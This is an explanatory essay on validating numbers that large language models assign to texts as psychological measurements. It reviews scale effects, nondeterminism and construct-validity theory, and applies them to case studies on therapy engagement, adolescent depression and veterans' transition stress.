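# Validating language model scores without knowing how the model produced them

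## What it means to read a model's number as a measurement

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of the rating that researchers once hired people to do. Someone gives the model a text and a definition and asks for a number that rates a quality of the text, such as how toxic a comment is, how anxious a caller sounds or how good an essay is. This number, called an LLM score, is then used in a statistical analysis or a decision about a person. Validating the score means finding out whether it supports the conclusions people draw from it. Researchers usually have to do this without knowing how the model produced the score, because they can see little of how most models represent such judgements internally, as Jo, Kim and Hee point out in *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026).

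*Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to score call-centre workers' diaries on thirteen features, including negative emotion. Each worker recorded a few spoken entries over the day, and a typist transcribed them for the model to read. The prompt told the model to act as an expert rater, go by the language of the transcript, avoid inferences the text did not support, and prefer the lower score when in doubt. The scale ran from 0.0 (absent) to 1.0 (dominant), with anchors in between, such as 0.3 to 0.4 for "moderate". A score of 0.6 for negative emotion is therefore a rating somewhat above moderate, not a probability or a share of the words.

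A reader might take a score of 0.6 to mean that the words in the transcript express a fair amount of negative emotion. To check that, one can give trained readers the same transcript and definition and see how they score it. This interpretation doesn't depend on what the speaker felt, so 0.6 would also be correct for an actor reading the same words aloud.

The reader might instead take the score to describe the speaker's state that day. That interpretation needs evidence, gathered from the same person over time, that the score of their words rises as they feel worse and falls as they feel better. The score would mislead for a worker who complains fluently but feels fine, or one who is miserable but says little. What people say also depends on what they were asked. Jeong and colleagues asked their participants at midday and in the evening to describe the stress of the past hours, so some of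 the negative language in the transcripts is simply an answer to the question.

A third reader takes 0.6 as the person's usual level and concludes that they have a gloomy temperament. Supporting that reading would require averaging many days of diaries and comparing the result with other people's, because one day is weak evidence of temperament. Speech researchers face the same ambiguity. *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity* (2026) notes that using the acoustics of a single word as evidence of a clinical condition assumes that the value reflects the speaker's current state. As the title states, the prosody reflected differences between speakers more than the severity of either condition.

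Evidence for one of these readings does little to support the others, yet software that adapts to its users tends to rely on the second without any check that it holds. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* (Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska, 2026) lists the assumptions behind such software: that a single value indicates the user's current state, that changes in the value come from the user and not from the measurement process, and that the value is reliable enough to act on in real time. They scored call-centre conversations repeatedly on 213 such metrics, and 31 met their reliability criteria.

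### How a model produces a number

An LLM does one thing over and over: given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. To get a score, software joins the instruction and the transcript into one sequence and splits it into tokens. The model processes the sequence and assigns each token *k* in its vocabulary a raw value *z*. A function called softmax then turns the raw values into probabilities that add up to one:

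$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*T* is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates probability on the likeliest token, and a high one spreads it more evenly. The model draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, though at temperature zero it should in theory always pick the likeliest token, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. It then adds the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the process. A number like 0.6 typically takes several rounds, one each for the zero, the point and the six. If the model writes out reasoning first, that text also becomes part of the sequence, so the score depends on it too.

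There is more in the probabilities than the winning token shows. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, asked models to rate political texts from 1 to 9. They stopped at 9 because some models split two-digit numbers into two tokens, and with single digits the whole range of answers is visible at one step. A researcher can then take the most probable digit, or average all nine digits by their probabilities:

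$$s = \frac{\sum_{n=1}^{9} n \cdot P(n)}{\sum_{n=1}^{9} P(n)}$$

Suppose a model gives one text probability 0.5 of "6", 0.3 of "5" and 0.2 of "3", and another text 0.5 of "6", 0.3 of "7" and 0.2 of "8". The most probable answer is 6 both times, but the probability-weighted averages are 5.1 and 6.7. Licht and colleagues found that averaging gave better measurements than taking the model's stated number, though it helps less where a model puts nearly all its probability on one digit. The larger of two Llama models they compared concentrated its probability this way more than the smaller one.

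At temperature 0 there is no random draw, so identical requests return nearly identical scores. Jeong and colleagues ran 200 transcripts through GPT-5.2 five times at that setting, and the standard error of measurement for negative emotion was 0.016 on the 0-to-1 scale. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep only so many digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation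 in token probabilities and found it negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and considerable for those between about 0.2 and 0.8. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) cites earlier tests in which hosted models differed from run to run under supposedly deterministic settings.

Engineers can remove this last variation by keeping the order of the additions the same for every batch size. The score would then repeat perfectly, but its meaning would be no clearer.

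### Why the steps on the scale need not be equal

When a prompt asks an LLM for a number from 0 to 100, nothing in the procedure just described ensures that the scores are evenly spaced like the marks on a ruler. The difference between 20 and 30 may not mean the same as the difference between 70 and 80. The model picks number tokens by their probability in context, and some numbers are more common than others. Licht and colleagues note that in Dolma, a large public collection of training text, "25 percent" occurs about five million times, compared with about one million for 24 or 26 percent. Uneven frequencies like these are the likely reason that models scoring from 0 to 100 often settle on multiples of 5 and 10.

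On shorter scales, the clustering can be even cruder. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B gave most of the campaign advertisements in Licht and colleagues' data either a 1 or an 8 out of 9. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 marked Thai bar-exam essays in half-point steps. In the 15 cases that other graders also marked, every score it gave was 3.5 or 7.5, although its justifications were coherent legal analysis. GPT-5 made a different error on a clinical scale from 0 to 5, where *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) found that it tended to score true 0s as 1s and true 5s as 4s. A one-point difference in its scores near either end of that scale therefore doesn't represent the same change as a one-point difference in the middle.

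One can test whether a model's scores behave like measurements by changing only the scale. Going from a 0-to-1 scale to a 0-to-100 scale should be a change of units, like going from metres to centimetres. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) used models to judge answers and compared their scores on each of these scales with their scores on a five-point scale. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, 20.8% of the 0-to-1 scores differed from the five-point scores by more than ten points after conversion to a common scale, compared with 7.6% of the 0-to-100 scores.

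Jo and colleagues did this more systematically, using five recent models and sixteen scales to score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity. They varied the number of points on the scale, whether it used whole numbers or fractions, and whether it included negative values, changing one feature at a time. A single change shifted scores by about 0.10 on average, on a range of 0 to 1, and moved roughly a fifth of the texts into a different third of the scale. The worker's 0.6 is in the middle third, and an upward shift of 0.10 would put it in the top third. A detailed rubric did not reduce the effect, which suggests that the problem comes from turning a judgement into a number rather than from vague criteria.

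People don't use rating scales like rulers either, so Jo and colleagues treat the 1-to-5 agreement scale as ordinal, meaning that its numbers give an order but the distances between them aren't guaranteed. But a model's relationship to the numbers differs from a human rater's, as *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) argues, so we can't assume that findings about how people use a scale also apply to models.

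Distances can be earned by another route. Show the model two texts at a time, ask which is more negative, and fit a Bradley–Terry model, which places each text *i* at a position *z* such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_i}+e^{z_j}}$$

Anywhere on the scale, a gap of 1 then means that the higher text wins about 73% of the time. But these positions are relative to the other texts in the set, so a manager could not use them to tell whether this worker is doing badly today. A manager could reasonably, with some caution, read a direct score of 0.6 as more than 0.3, but not as twice as much.

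### Construct, state, reliability, validity

A construct is the attribute that a score is meant to measure, as a theory defines it. Negative emotion, as a psychologist would define it, is an example. The worker's actual condition on the day is a latent state, which nobody observes directly and people infer from signs such as words, tone and answers to questions. *From Traces to Measures* (Simons, Wong and colleagues, 2024) compares this with the mercury thermometer, which scientists used to learn about temperature rather than the expansion of mercury. The paper treats an LLM score the same way, as a noisy indicator of something else.

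The reference measure is the human rating, questionnaire or outcome that researchers check the score against. Simons and colleagues advise against calling it the truth, because a questionnaire is also just an indicator of the latent state. If the model's score and the questionnaire result differ for a worker, either may be wrong.

Reliability is the extent to which a score stays the same when the measurement is repeated or the rater changes. An LLM at temperature 0 may repeat its own scores almost exactly while another model, given the same text and instruction, returns very different ones. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, gave 1,946 transcripts of company earnings calls to seven models from seven developers. Across thirteen measures, the average rank correlation between models was 0.52, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.85 for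 sentiment and lowest, at 0.23, for the measure with the most explicit rule, a count of specific words such as names, dates and sums of money, divided by the length of the text.

A score is valid if it supports the interpretation placed on it. A score can easily be reliable without being valid. For example, a program that scored transcripts by counting their letters would always give the same transcript the same score. Boustanifar and Mansouri call agreement between models necessary for validity but not sufficient. They are surely right that it is not sufficient, but calling it necessary seems too strong when the question is about one particular model, since that model could be accurate even if the others are not. If models disagree, they cannot all be right, and a researcher who picked one without checking has no grounds for thinking it was a good one.

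These definitions apply when a model is used to measure a person. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this use from using a model as a simulated subject and from measuring the model's own psychological properties, and holds that each needs its own evaluation standards.

### Five sources of evidence

The usual authority on evidence of validity is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a handbook published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. The 2014 edition defines validity for an interpretation of scores for a particular use, so the statement "this test is valid" is incomplete. Someone who wants to interpret the worker's 0.6 in two ways needs evidence for each interpretation. The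 *Standards* list five sources of such evidence.

The first kind of evidence is test content, which concerns whether the measure covers the whole construct or only its most obvious part. In *Text Psychometrics*, Low, Mair and colleagues examined text-scoring methods on crisis-counselling conversations and Reddit posts, and asked whether a method picks up the full range of ways in which people express a problem. A scorer that recognises an eating disorder only when the writer names it fails this test, even if it does well on posts that name the disorder. Low and colleagues also observe that text-scoring studies in psychology mostly check only how well a method predicts human labels, which would not be enough to publish a questionnaire.

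Evidence from response processes concerns what happens between the question and the answer. The *Standards* extend it to judges: someone grading the content of an essay should not be swayed by the handwriting. Boustanifar and Mansouri asked each model for a written justification along with its score, and in some cases two models cited the same feature of a transcript and drew opposite conclusions from it. At most one of them can have been applying the construct as defined. (Whether a written justification reports the actual process is another matter.)

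Internal structure means that the parts of a measure relate to one another as the theory predicts. In the diary data, scores for positive and negative emotion correlated at −0.52, and scores for anxiety and tentative language at 0.65. These correlations look sensible, but one model produced all the scores from the same texts, so some of the pattern may come from how the model associates the features rather than from how they are related in the workers.

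To examine a score's relations to other variables, researchers compare it with different measures of the same construct and with things it should predict. The seven models agreed more on sentiment in the earnings calls than on anything else, yet their average score correlated at only about 0.3 with an established measure that counts positive and negative words. Either measure could be the worse one, and the models' agreement does not show which.

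Finally, testing has consequences, intended or not. Jeong and colleagues say they did not establish what happens when people act on their scores. They do warn that if the employer sponsors the diaries, participation may not be voluntary in practice, and they would keep individual results from the employer.

The *Standards* do not require all five kinds of evidence every time. The evidence a user needs depends on what the interpretation claims, and evidence about process becomes central only when the claim involves a process. If the claim is only that a pupil solved the equation, the pupil could have used any of several methods. Much of the disagreement over LLM scores is about whether "this person feels bad today" is also a claim that doesn't involve a process.

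### Two senses of "interpretable"

When Krzemińska and colleagues ask whether scores are interpretable, they mean whether we can conclude something definite about the user from a given value. Computer scientists who ask whether a model is interpretable generally mean whether anyone understands how it works. These two questions can have different answers, though they are easy to confuse.

Knowing exactly how a score was produced doesn't settle what it means. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), for two decades the default tool in psychological text research, scores a text by the share of its words that fall in fixed categories. Anyone can trace every step, but LIWC ignores context, so "I'm not angry" counts towards anger, and a high score may or may not mean an angry speaker. An LLM can take account of the "not", but no one has followed the whole computation from the transcript to 0.6,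 and Jeong and colleagues concede that their behavioural data cannot determine what internal representations lie behind their results.

There are four answers to whether a score can have a clear meaning when nobody understands how the model produced it. The first is that a score measures a construct, however it was produced, if it rises and falls with everything the theory says it should. These predicted relations are called the nomological network. A stricter answer is that the scoring process must also follow the construct. This is in line with a condition that Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, takes from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom and his co-authors, that the attribute must exist and changes in it must cause changes in the score. The third is to look for evidence in the model's internal computations, which is especially appealing when the score is the model's rating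 of its own confidence. The fourth is to leave single scores uninterpreted and use them only in bulk, for estimates about groups that researchers correct with a small validation sample. Boustanifar and Mansouri credit this correction to Ludwig and colleagues.

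## The view that a score is validated by its relations to other measures

Psychologists had to validate instruments they did not understand long before there were language models. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association was deciding what to investigate about a test before publishing it, and it had trouble with tests of attributes such as anxiety. One can check a multiple-choice spelling test against dictation, but there is no such standard for anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, committee members Cronbach and Meehl (1955) answered that making clear what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs. They called a system of interlocking laws a nomological network. Some of the laws relate constructs to one another, as when a theory predicts that anxious people are more prone to depression. Others relate constructs to observable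 things, and Cronbach and Meehl required every construct's network to include some laws of this kind. On this view, a test measures anxiety to the extent that its scores have the relations the network predicts for anxiety.

Their main example is an invented test X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students hate failing. X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class, vocational aims or values, all of which should correlate somewhat with a test of ambition. These results make ambition an unlikely explanation, and the researcher can reach that conclusion without knowing what students think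 while answering the questions.

Psychologists call it convergent validity when measures that should agree do agree, and discriminant validity when measures that should be unrelated are unrelated. Discriminant evidence is easy to neglect. Suppose a model scored the call-centre workers' diaries for anxiety by how much they complained. Its scores would probably still correlate with an anxiety questionnaire, because anxious people complain more. Researchers would need a separate measure of complaining to tell whether the scores reflect anxiety or just complaining.

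Predictions also count for more when they are unlike each other. Cronbach and Meehl describe a personality scale built to identify hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored high on it, and so did professional actors and high-school students whose classmates thought them irresponsible. A clinician who knew the scale could have predicted these results. Anyone who thinks the scale measures something else has to find another explanation that accounts for both the hunters and the actors.

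Cronbach and Meehl thought that watching people take a test was one of the best informal ways to learn what the scores depend on, and they mention a navy aptitude test that turned out to involve two different abilities. But they list the study of process as only one kind of evidence among several. People trusted the mercury thermometer before the kinetic theory of heat explained it, because observers agreed on its readings and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same mark. They had first checked it against the sense of touch, and later trusted it over touch. Similarly, intelligence tests were at first accepted because they agreed with teachers' judgements. If a child later scored 135 and three teachers called the child stupid, psychologists doubted the teachers. An LLM score could likewise start out as an imitation of human ratings and end up as the better measure.

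### Stating the argument before testing it

A network of laws is hard to produce, and few researchers have done it. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, reports relative agreement among theorists that nobody has found nomological networks of the original kind in education or the social sciences. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, blames researchers for not trying and concludes that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown. In practice, researchers often call a measure "validated" once someone has published a few correlations in the expected direction.

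The measurement theorist Michael Kane offered a more manageable procedure. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), he says that to validate an interpretation or use of scores is to evaluate how plausible the claims based on them are. One first writes out the argument that leads from the test response to the conclusion, including its assumptions, and then tests the steps. Kane distinguishes four types of inference, which can be illustrated with a manager who wants to lighten the workload of any worker whose diary scores 0.6 or more for negative emotion.

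The scoring inference goes from the transcript to the number, and assumes that the rubric requires a 0.6 for those words. Generalisation goes from this transcript to others the worker might have recorded that day, and fails if an entry made an hour later would have scored 0.3. Extrapolation goes from the diary to how the worker feels when not talking to a recorder. The decision rule is to lighten the workload of people who score above 0.6, which assumes that doing so does more good than harm. Each step needs its own evidence, but an argument that stops at scoring needs evidence only for that step.

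None of these steps requires looking inside the instrument unless the interpretation is itself about a process. Hathcoat quotes Kane's remark that one can find out whether people can do a job without deeply understanding how they do it. For example, an employer who has seen a typist produce clean pages for a year can trust the typist's work without knowing how the typist's fingers move. Hathcoat contrasts Kane's view with a causal definition, under which validity depends entirely on whether the attribute causes the score. On Kane's view, whether an LLM score deserves the same trust as the typist depends on whether someone has checked it for long enough and in enough different situations.

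### A scale for engagement in therapy

*Development and validation of large language model rating scales* (Eberhardt, Vehlen and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more thorough attempts to validate LLM scores by their relations to other measures. The study scored how engaged patients were in psychotherapy, using recordings of 1,131 sessions with 155 patients at a university clinic in Germany. It defines an LLM rating scale as something like a questionnaire with several items, which a model answers after reading a text.

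Speech-recognition software transcribed the sessions with a word error rate of about 27%, though most sentences kept their meaning. ChatGPT then wrote 120 candidate items based on a published theory of engagement, which covers motivation, the relationship with the therapist, effort within and between sessions, and treatment success. A typical item was a request to rate how motivated the patient was, from 0 to 100. To keep the transcripts private, the researchers ran a small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on their own computer. They cut the transcripts into 4,574 segments, about four per session, and had the model rate each segment on each item separately. The roughly 549,000 ratings took about 60 hours.

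An automatic procedure cut the 120 items to eight. It first removed items with badly distributed scores and items that correlated poorly with the rest. It then kept the eight that correlated best with questionnaires that patients and therapists had filled in. The patient's engagement score is the average of those eight items.

The score correlated with all the measures it was expected to correlate with. The table gives the correlations in the full sample and the coefficients from a stricter analysis, in which the researchers chose the items on two-thirds of the patients and tested those items on the remaining third, repeating this with different splits.

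| Measure | Who rated it | Correlation with the LLM score | Cross-validated coefficient (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation at session 15 | Patient | 0.413 | 0.174 (0.059 to 0.289) |
| Alliance with the therapist | Patient | 0.376 | 0.167 (0.007 to 0.326) |
| Alliance with the patient | Therapist | 0.406 | 0.193 (0.042 to 0.344) |
| Coping with problems | Patient | 0.337 | 0.305 (0.055 to 0.555) |
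| Effort between sessions | Therapist | 0.390 | 0.278 (0.065 to 0.490) |
| Symptoms at session 25 | Patient | −0.304 | −0.177 (−0.344 to −0.009) |

The last two columns come from different kinds of analysis, so the sizes of their values aren't comparable. No interval in the last column includes zero, though two come close.

Patients' and therapists' ratings of their alliance correlate at only 0.416, so these correlations are less modest than they may look. The score from a small model reading an error-ridden transcript matched the therapist's rating about as closely as the patient's rating did. The score also carried some information about change within a person. In sessions where a patient scored above their own average, the patient reported a somewhat better alliance (0.041, with an interval from 0.008 to 0.073) and more success in coping (0.121, from 0.036 to 0.205), and the therapist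 reported more effort between sessions (0.094, from 0.002 to 0.187). These effects are small, and the last is barely distinguishable from zero.

One difficulty is that Eberhardt and colleagues chose the scale's items for their correlations with the same questionnaires they then used to validate it. Cross-validation addresses chance by showing that items chosen on some patients still work on others, but it cannot show that the score would relate to anything the researchers did not select for. They also included no measure that engagement should be unrelated to, such as how talkative or educated the patient is. Every questionnaire in the table is about therapy going well or the patient feeling better, so a score that measured how well therapy was going, rather than engagement, would also have passed.

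How ill patients were at the start could explain the correlation with later symptoms, which seems the most persuasive result because it resembles a prediction. Patients who were less ill may have found it easier to engage and also had fewer symptoms at session 25. The analysis, as the paper describes it, adjusts for differences between therapists but not for initial severity.

### Which construct the eight items measure

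The theory behind the candidate items covered several aspects of engagement. The eight retained items cover effort between sessions, homework completion, motivation for homework, accountability for homework, participation in assigned exercises, use of techniques outside sessions, putting behavioural changes into practice, and readiness for sessions. Most of this happens at home during the week, and the model had no direct record of what patients did there. In many cases it scored how consistently a patient does homework from a quarter of a session in which homework may not have come up.

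Eberhardt and colleagues suggest that the conversation contains cues about work between sessions, such as a patient mentioning an exercise they tried. That is plausible, and it would make the score an indirect but reasonable measure of that work. The therapist's rating isn't conclusive evidence, though, because the therapist didn't see the patient do the work either. Both the rating and the score were based on what the patient said in the session, so a patient who talks convincingly about homework could make both inaccurate.

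Other constructs would fit the same correlations. The score might measure how much of the conversation is about homework, which depends on the therapist as well as the patient (the transcripts contain both sides). It might also measure whether the patient seems cooperative. Records of the homework patients handed in would help to distinguish these possibilities, as would sessions in which the therapist happened not to ask about homework. Without such evidence, the correlations only weakly support calling the score "engagement", which is what the researchers set out to measure.

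### What a reliability of 0.95 shows

Of the study's figures, the reliability looks most like proof. McDonald's omega, which measures how far the items of a scale vary together, was 0.953, and researchers usually accept anything above 0.70.

Suppose a scale has *n* items, and a single common factor explains a share *v* of the variance of each. When one adds the items up, the factor pushes all of them in the same direction, so its contribution to the variance of the total grows with the square of the number of items, as *n*²*v*. The parts that the items do not share partly cancel out, and contribute only *n*(1 − *v*). Omega is the factor's share of the total, which simplifies to

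$$\omega = \frac{nv}{nv + (1-v)}$$

In the full sample, the common factor explained 71.5% of the items' variance on average. With eight items, the formula gives 5.72 / (5.72 + 0.285), or 0.953. In the cross-validated analysis, the factor explained 69.1%, and the formula gives 0.947. Both results match the reported values.

The formula does not depend on what the factor is. If Llama's answers to all eight questions came from a general impression of each patient as good or bad, with a little noise, omega could still be 0.953. Asking each question separately stops the model from copying its earlier answers, but it processes the same text each time and would form the same impression. Psychologists have long known this tendency in human raters as the halo effect.

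The selection procedure made a high omega almost inevitable. It kept only items with a loading of at least 0.70 on the common factor, so the factor explained at least 49% of each item's variance. Eight items that just met this minimum would have an omega of about 0.88.

Cronbach and Meehl warned that high internal consistency may even lower validity. High consistency supports a test only if the theory predicts that the items should correlate strongly, and the theory of engagement that Eberhardt and colleagues started from has rather distinct parts. For example, a patient can like the therapist but never do the homework. One statistic in the study, RMSEA, is a sign that a single factor may not fully explain how the items relate. RMSEA measures how badly the relations among the items fit the assumption of one common factor, and values below 0.08 are usually acceptable. It was 0.108 in the full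 sample and 0.135 after cross-validation, while three other fit statistics were within their limits. Eberhardt and colleagues point out that RMSEA tends to exaggerate misfit in small models like theirs. It is also possible that the misfit arises because the three items containing "homework" resemble each other for reasons that have little to do with engagement.

A strong common factor has misled researchers about LLMs. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the results of many models on many benchmarks. Earlier researchers had extracted common factors from such results and interpreted them as capabilities, but the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model size. The statistics correctly showed that something made the results correlate, but did not show that it was a capability.

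### Choosing items by the information they add

Most automated scoring starts from a rubric or human ratings and counts the model as right when it reproduces them. *Augmenting Rating-Scale Measures with Text-Derived Items* (Watson, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) drops this requirement and applies the relational view in an unusually pure form. Its method, Information-Determined Scoring, measures how much each LLM-scored item adds to what an existing scale reveals about a trait, and keeps the items that add the most.

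The researchers tested the method on depression among 693 high school students in Shaanxi Province, China. The students had written an essay, completed twelve sentences and answered a questionnaire, from which the researchers used 19 items. One model translated the essays and sentences into English. Another, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored each text using four prompts, based on: comparison with a typical peer, level of clinical concern, agreement with a statement about the student's emotional state, and a descriptive rubric. Scoring each student's thirteen texts with the four prompts produced 52 candidate items.

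To compare the candidates, Watson and colleagues used item response theory, which models how the answer to an item depends on a person's position *θ* on the trait. For a yes-or-no item, the probability of a "yes" is

$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where *b* is the level of depression at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and *a* is how sharply the answer changes around that level. The information that the item provides is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). An item with *a* = 2 therefore provides four times as much information at its midpoint as one with *a* = 1. Information adds up across items, and the more there is, the smaller the standard error of a person's estimated position. Watson and colleagues fixed the values of *a* and *b* for the 19 questionnaire items, added one candidate at a time, and measured the gain.

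They built the longer of their two extended tests from the best candidate for each of the thirteen texts, and tried it on data they had set aside from 231 students. In simulations of a test that chooses each question based on earlier answers, 46.3% of the students reached a standard error of 0.3 or less after ten questions, compared with 35.5% for the questionnaire alone. At best, the texts were worth 6.3 extra questionnaire items. The estimates also explained about three percentage points more of the variance in the students' self-rated suicidal intent. This is better evidence than the correlations in the engagement study, because the researchers had not used those ratings to choose the items.

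A second trial with 3,000 artificial students gave much larger gains, up to the equivalent of 16 items. But a language model had written these students' texts from descriptions that included their level of depression. Another model could evidently recover much of that information from the texts, which is easier than estimating depression from a real teenager's essay.

Watson and colleagues used only one LLM item per text because they found that several scores from the same text could agree for reasons unrelated to the trait. Treating such scores as separate evidence makes a test look more precise than it is. This is a reason for further caution about the engagement scale, because its eight items all come from the same transcripts.

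The method's drawback is how it defines information. The 19 questionnaire items determine where each student stands on the trait, and a new item is informative if it follows that position closely, whatever the reason. If depressed students at these schools tended to write shorter essays, a prompt that led the model to reward length would look informative, although length only correlates with depression and is not part of it. Watson and colleagues openly accept this logic and suggest trying a wider range of scoring instructions, whether or not they seem relevant to people. That may be sensible for estimating depression among similar students. But at a school where depressed students wrote longer essays, the same item could push the estimates in the wrong direction, and researchers could not detect this from the original data.

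### Stress after leaving the military

A study of US veterans comes closer to the pattern of high and low correlations that Cronbach and Meehl had in mind. In *Use of a Large Language Model to Reveal Narrative Architectures*, Bonanno and three co-authors (2026) asked 106 veterans to talk for a few minutes about what returning to civilian life had been like. They then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the transcripts from 1 to 5 for transition stress, the strain of that return. They gave the model only a definition of transition stress and a description of each point on the scale. On 20 of the transcripts, its ratings correlated at 0.955 with the average of ten experts' ratings.

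The model's ratings correlated at 0.70 with the veterans' own ratings of how difficult their transition to civilian life had been. They correlated less with self-reported loneliness (0.42), post-traumatic stress (0.40), depression (0.34) and general proneness to anxiety (0.25). These figures might have been closer together if the model had merely registered how unhappy someone sounded. An established questionnaire about returning to civilian life was worse at distinguishing a difficult transition from general distress. It correlated at 0.75 with post-traumatic stress and 0.83 with depression, but only at 0.39 with the veterans' ratings of their transition.

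The 0.70 should be interpreted cautiously. The veterans rated the difficulty of their transition immediately after telling the story that the model scored, so telling it may have shaped their answer. Also, the comparison that the study presents as its test of discriminant validity covers only features of the text. The model's ratings had no noticeable relation to vocabulary or sentence length, but their correlation with the number of words was 0.32, almost as high as their correlation with depression.

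Bonanno may be right that longer transcripts got higher ratings because veterans who had a harder time had more to tell. But a model that gave stories higher ratings for their length alone would produce the same correlation. Cronbach and Meehl suggested squaring a correlation of this kind to see how much of a score's variance is irrelevant to the construct. If length has nothing to do with transition stress, at least 10% of the variance in the ratings is irrelevant. If stress makes people talk longer, there may be no problem. Researchers could test whether length itself affects the ratings by shortening the long transcripts without changing their content and having the model rate them again.

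### Human raters are opaque too

Defenders of the relational view reasonably argue that we can trust a score without knowing how the model produced it, since nobody knows how the ten experts produced theirs either. The experts read a transcript and wrote down a 4, and no one has traced what happened in their brains in between. Researchers in psychology and education have relied on such ratings for a century, judging them by whether raters agree and whether the ratings relate to other things as they should. It would be odd to hold a model to a stricter standard just because it is a model.

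The usual reply is that the opacity of human raters is easier to manage. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025), in *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, describe how testing organisations do this. The organisations give raters annotated examples and require them to pass a test before they start. They then have a second person score some of the answers, and they can mix in answers whose correct score experts have already agreed on. Casabianca and colleagues put human rating at the transparent end of a scale of scoring methods and prompting an LLM at the opposite end. That seems to overstate how transparent human rating is, since the transparency is mostly in the training and the rubric. A prompt can also be inspected, and pre-scored answers can be mixed into a model's work just as easily.

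A successful check supports a narrower conclusion when a model did the scoring than when a person did. When a teacher scores fifty essays well, we expect the fifty-first to go well too, even if it is in another typeface, because we have long experience with people. We have much less experience with models, and some of it is discouraging. Jo and colleagues found, for example, that changing the numbers on the scale can shift a model's scores.

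One can also ask people for their reasons. In another of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, a psychiatrist rates a patient as compulsively rigid, and explains that the patient seemed easygoing but leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. A colleague can then object that this is weak evidence. Models give reasons too, and Bonanno takes Gemini's written explanations to show that it attended to relevant parts of the stories, but Eberhardt and colleagues point out that such explanations have no causal link to the ratings. People can also invent explanations for their own judgements, so this difference is one of degree. Still, the psychiatrist can be asked to reconsider the rating, and may learn to disregard such evidence when rating other patients.

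Human raters get tired, like some people more than others, and mark down bad spelling when they are supposed to be judging content. Because testing organisations know about these errors, they can plan for them. Models do not always do worse. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) reports that when spelling mistakes were added to texts, an LLM system's scores hardly changed until more than 30% of the characters were wrong. Earlier studies had found that spelling had large effects on human raters. Repeating parts of the text generally lowered the LLM system's scores, whereas it had raised scores from older software. It is harder to say whether the system makes other errors that nobody thought to test for.

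Using several raters helps only if their errors differ. In the veterans study, a single expert's ratings had a reliability of 0.817, while the average of all ten experts' ratings had a reliability of 0.978, because one expert's leniency partly cancelled another's severity. Asking Gemini ten times at temperature 0 would produce nearly the same rating each time, with the same error. Ten different models would be a better panel, though models trained on similar text may share errors with each other and with people.

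Opacity alone is a poor reason to reject LLM scores, because anyone who applied it consistently would also have to reject expert raters' scores. But we accept an experienced rater's judgement on limited evidence because we already know a great deal about how people read and where they go wrong. Researchers have to gather comparable evidence about a model study by study, and they may have to gather it again when the model changes.

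## The view that the scoring process must follow the construct

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argued that researchers should validate a test by studying how the attribute it is meant to measure affects the scores, rather than how the scores correlate with other measures. They defined a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. On this definition, how anxiety relates to depression is a fact about anxiety, and is little evidence of whether a given test measures anxiety.

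Suppose the call-centre workers feel worse on days with long queues and also mention the queues in their diaries. A model that counted any mention of queues as negative emotion would produce scores that correlate with the workers' moods. But if a worker got good news from home on a busy day, their mood would lift and the score would stay high, because they would still mention the queue. Long queues cause both the bad moods and the high scores, and the moods have no effect on the scores. Under the causal definition, the model therefore isn't measuring mood, even if the correlation is strong.

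Nine years earlier, Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, had called for evidence that the processes a theory describes actually occur when people take the test. Borsboom and colleagues were defining validity, while Messick was describing evidence for it, and a score can meet either requirement without the other. The two arguments are easily confused because both can seem to require knowing how a score came about.

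### A cause that nobody has found

Whether mood affects the scores is a fact about the world, like whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone has tested it or believes it. GPT-5.2's diary scores could likewise be valid today even if no researcher ever works out how the model produces them, although researchers would then lack the evidence of validity.

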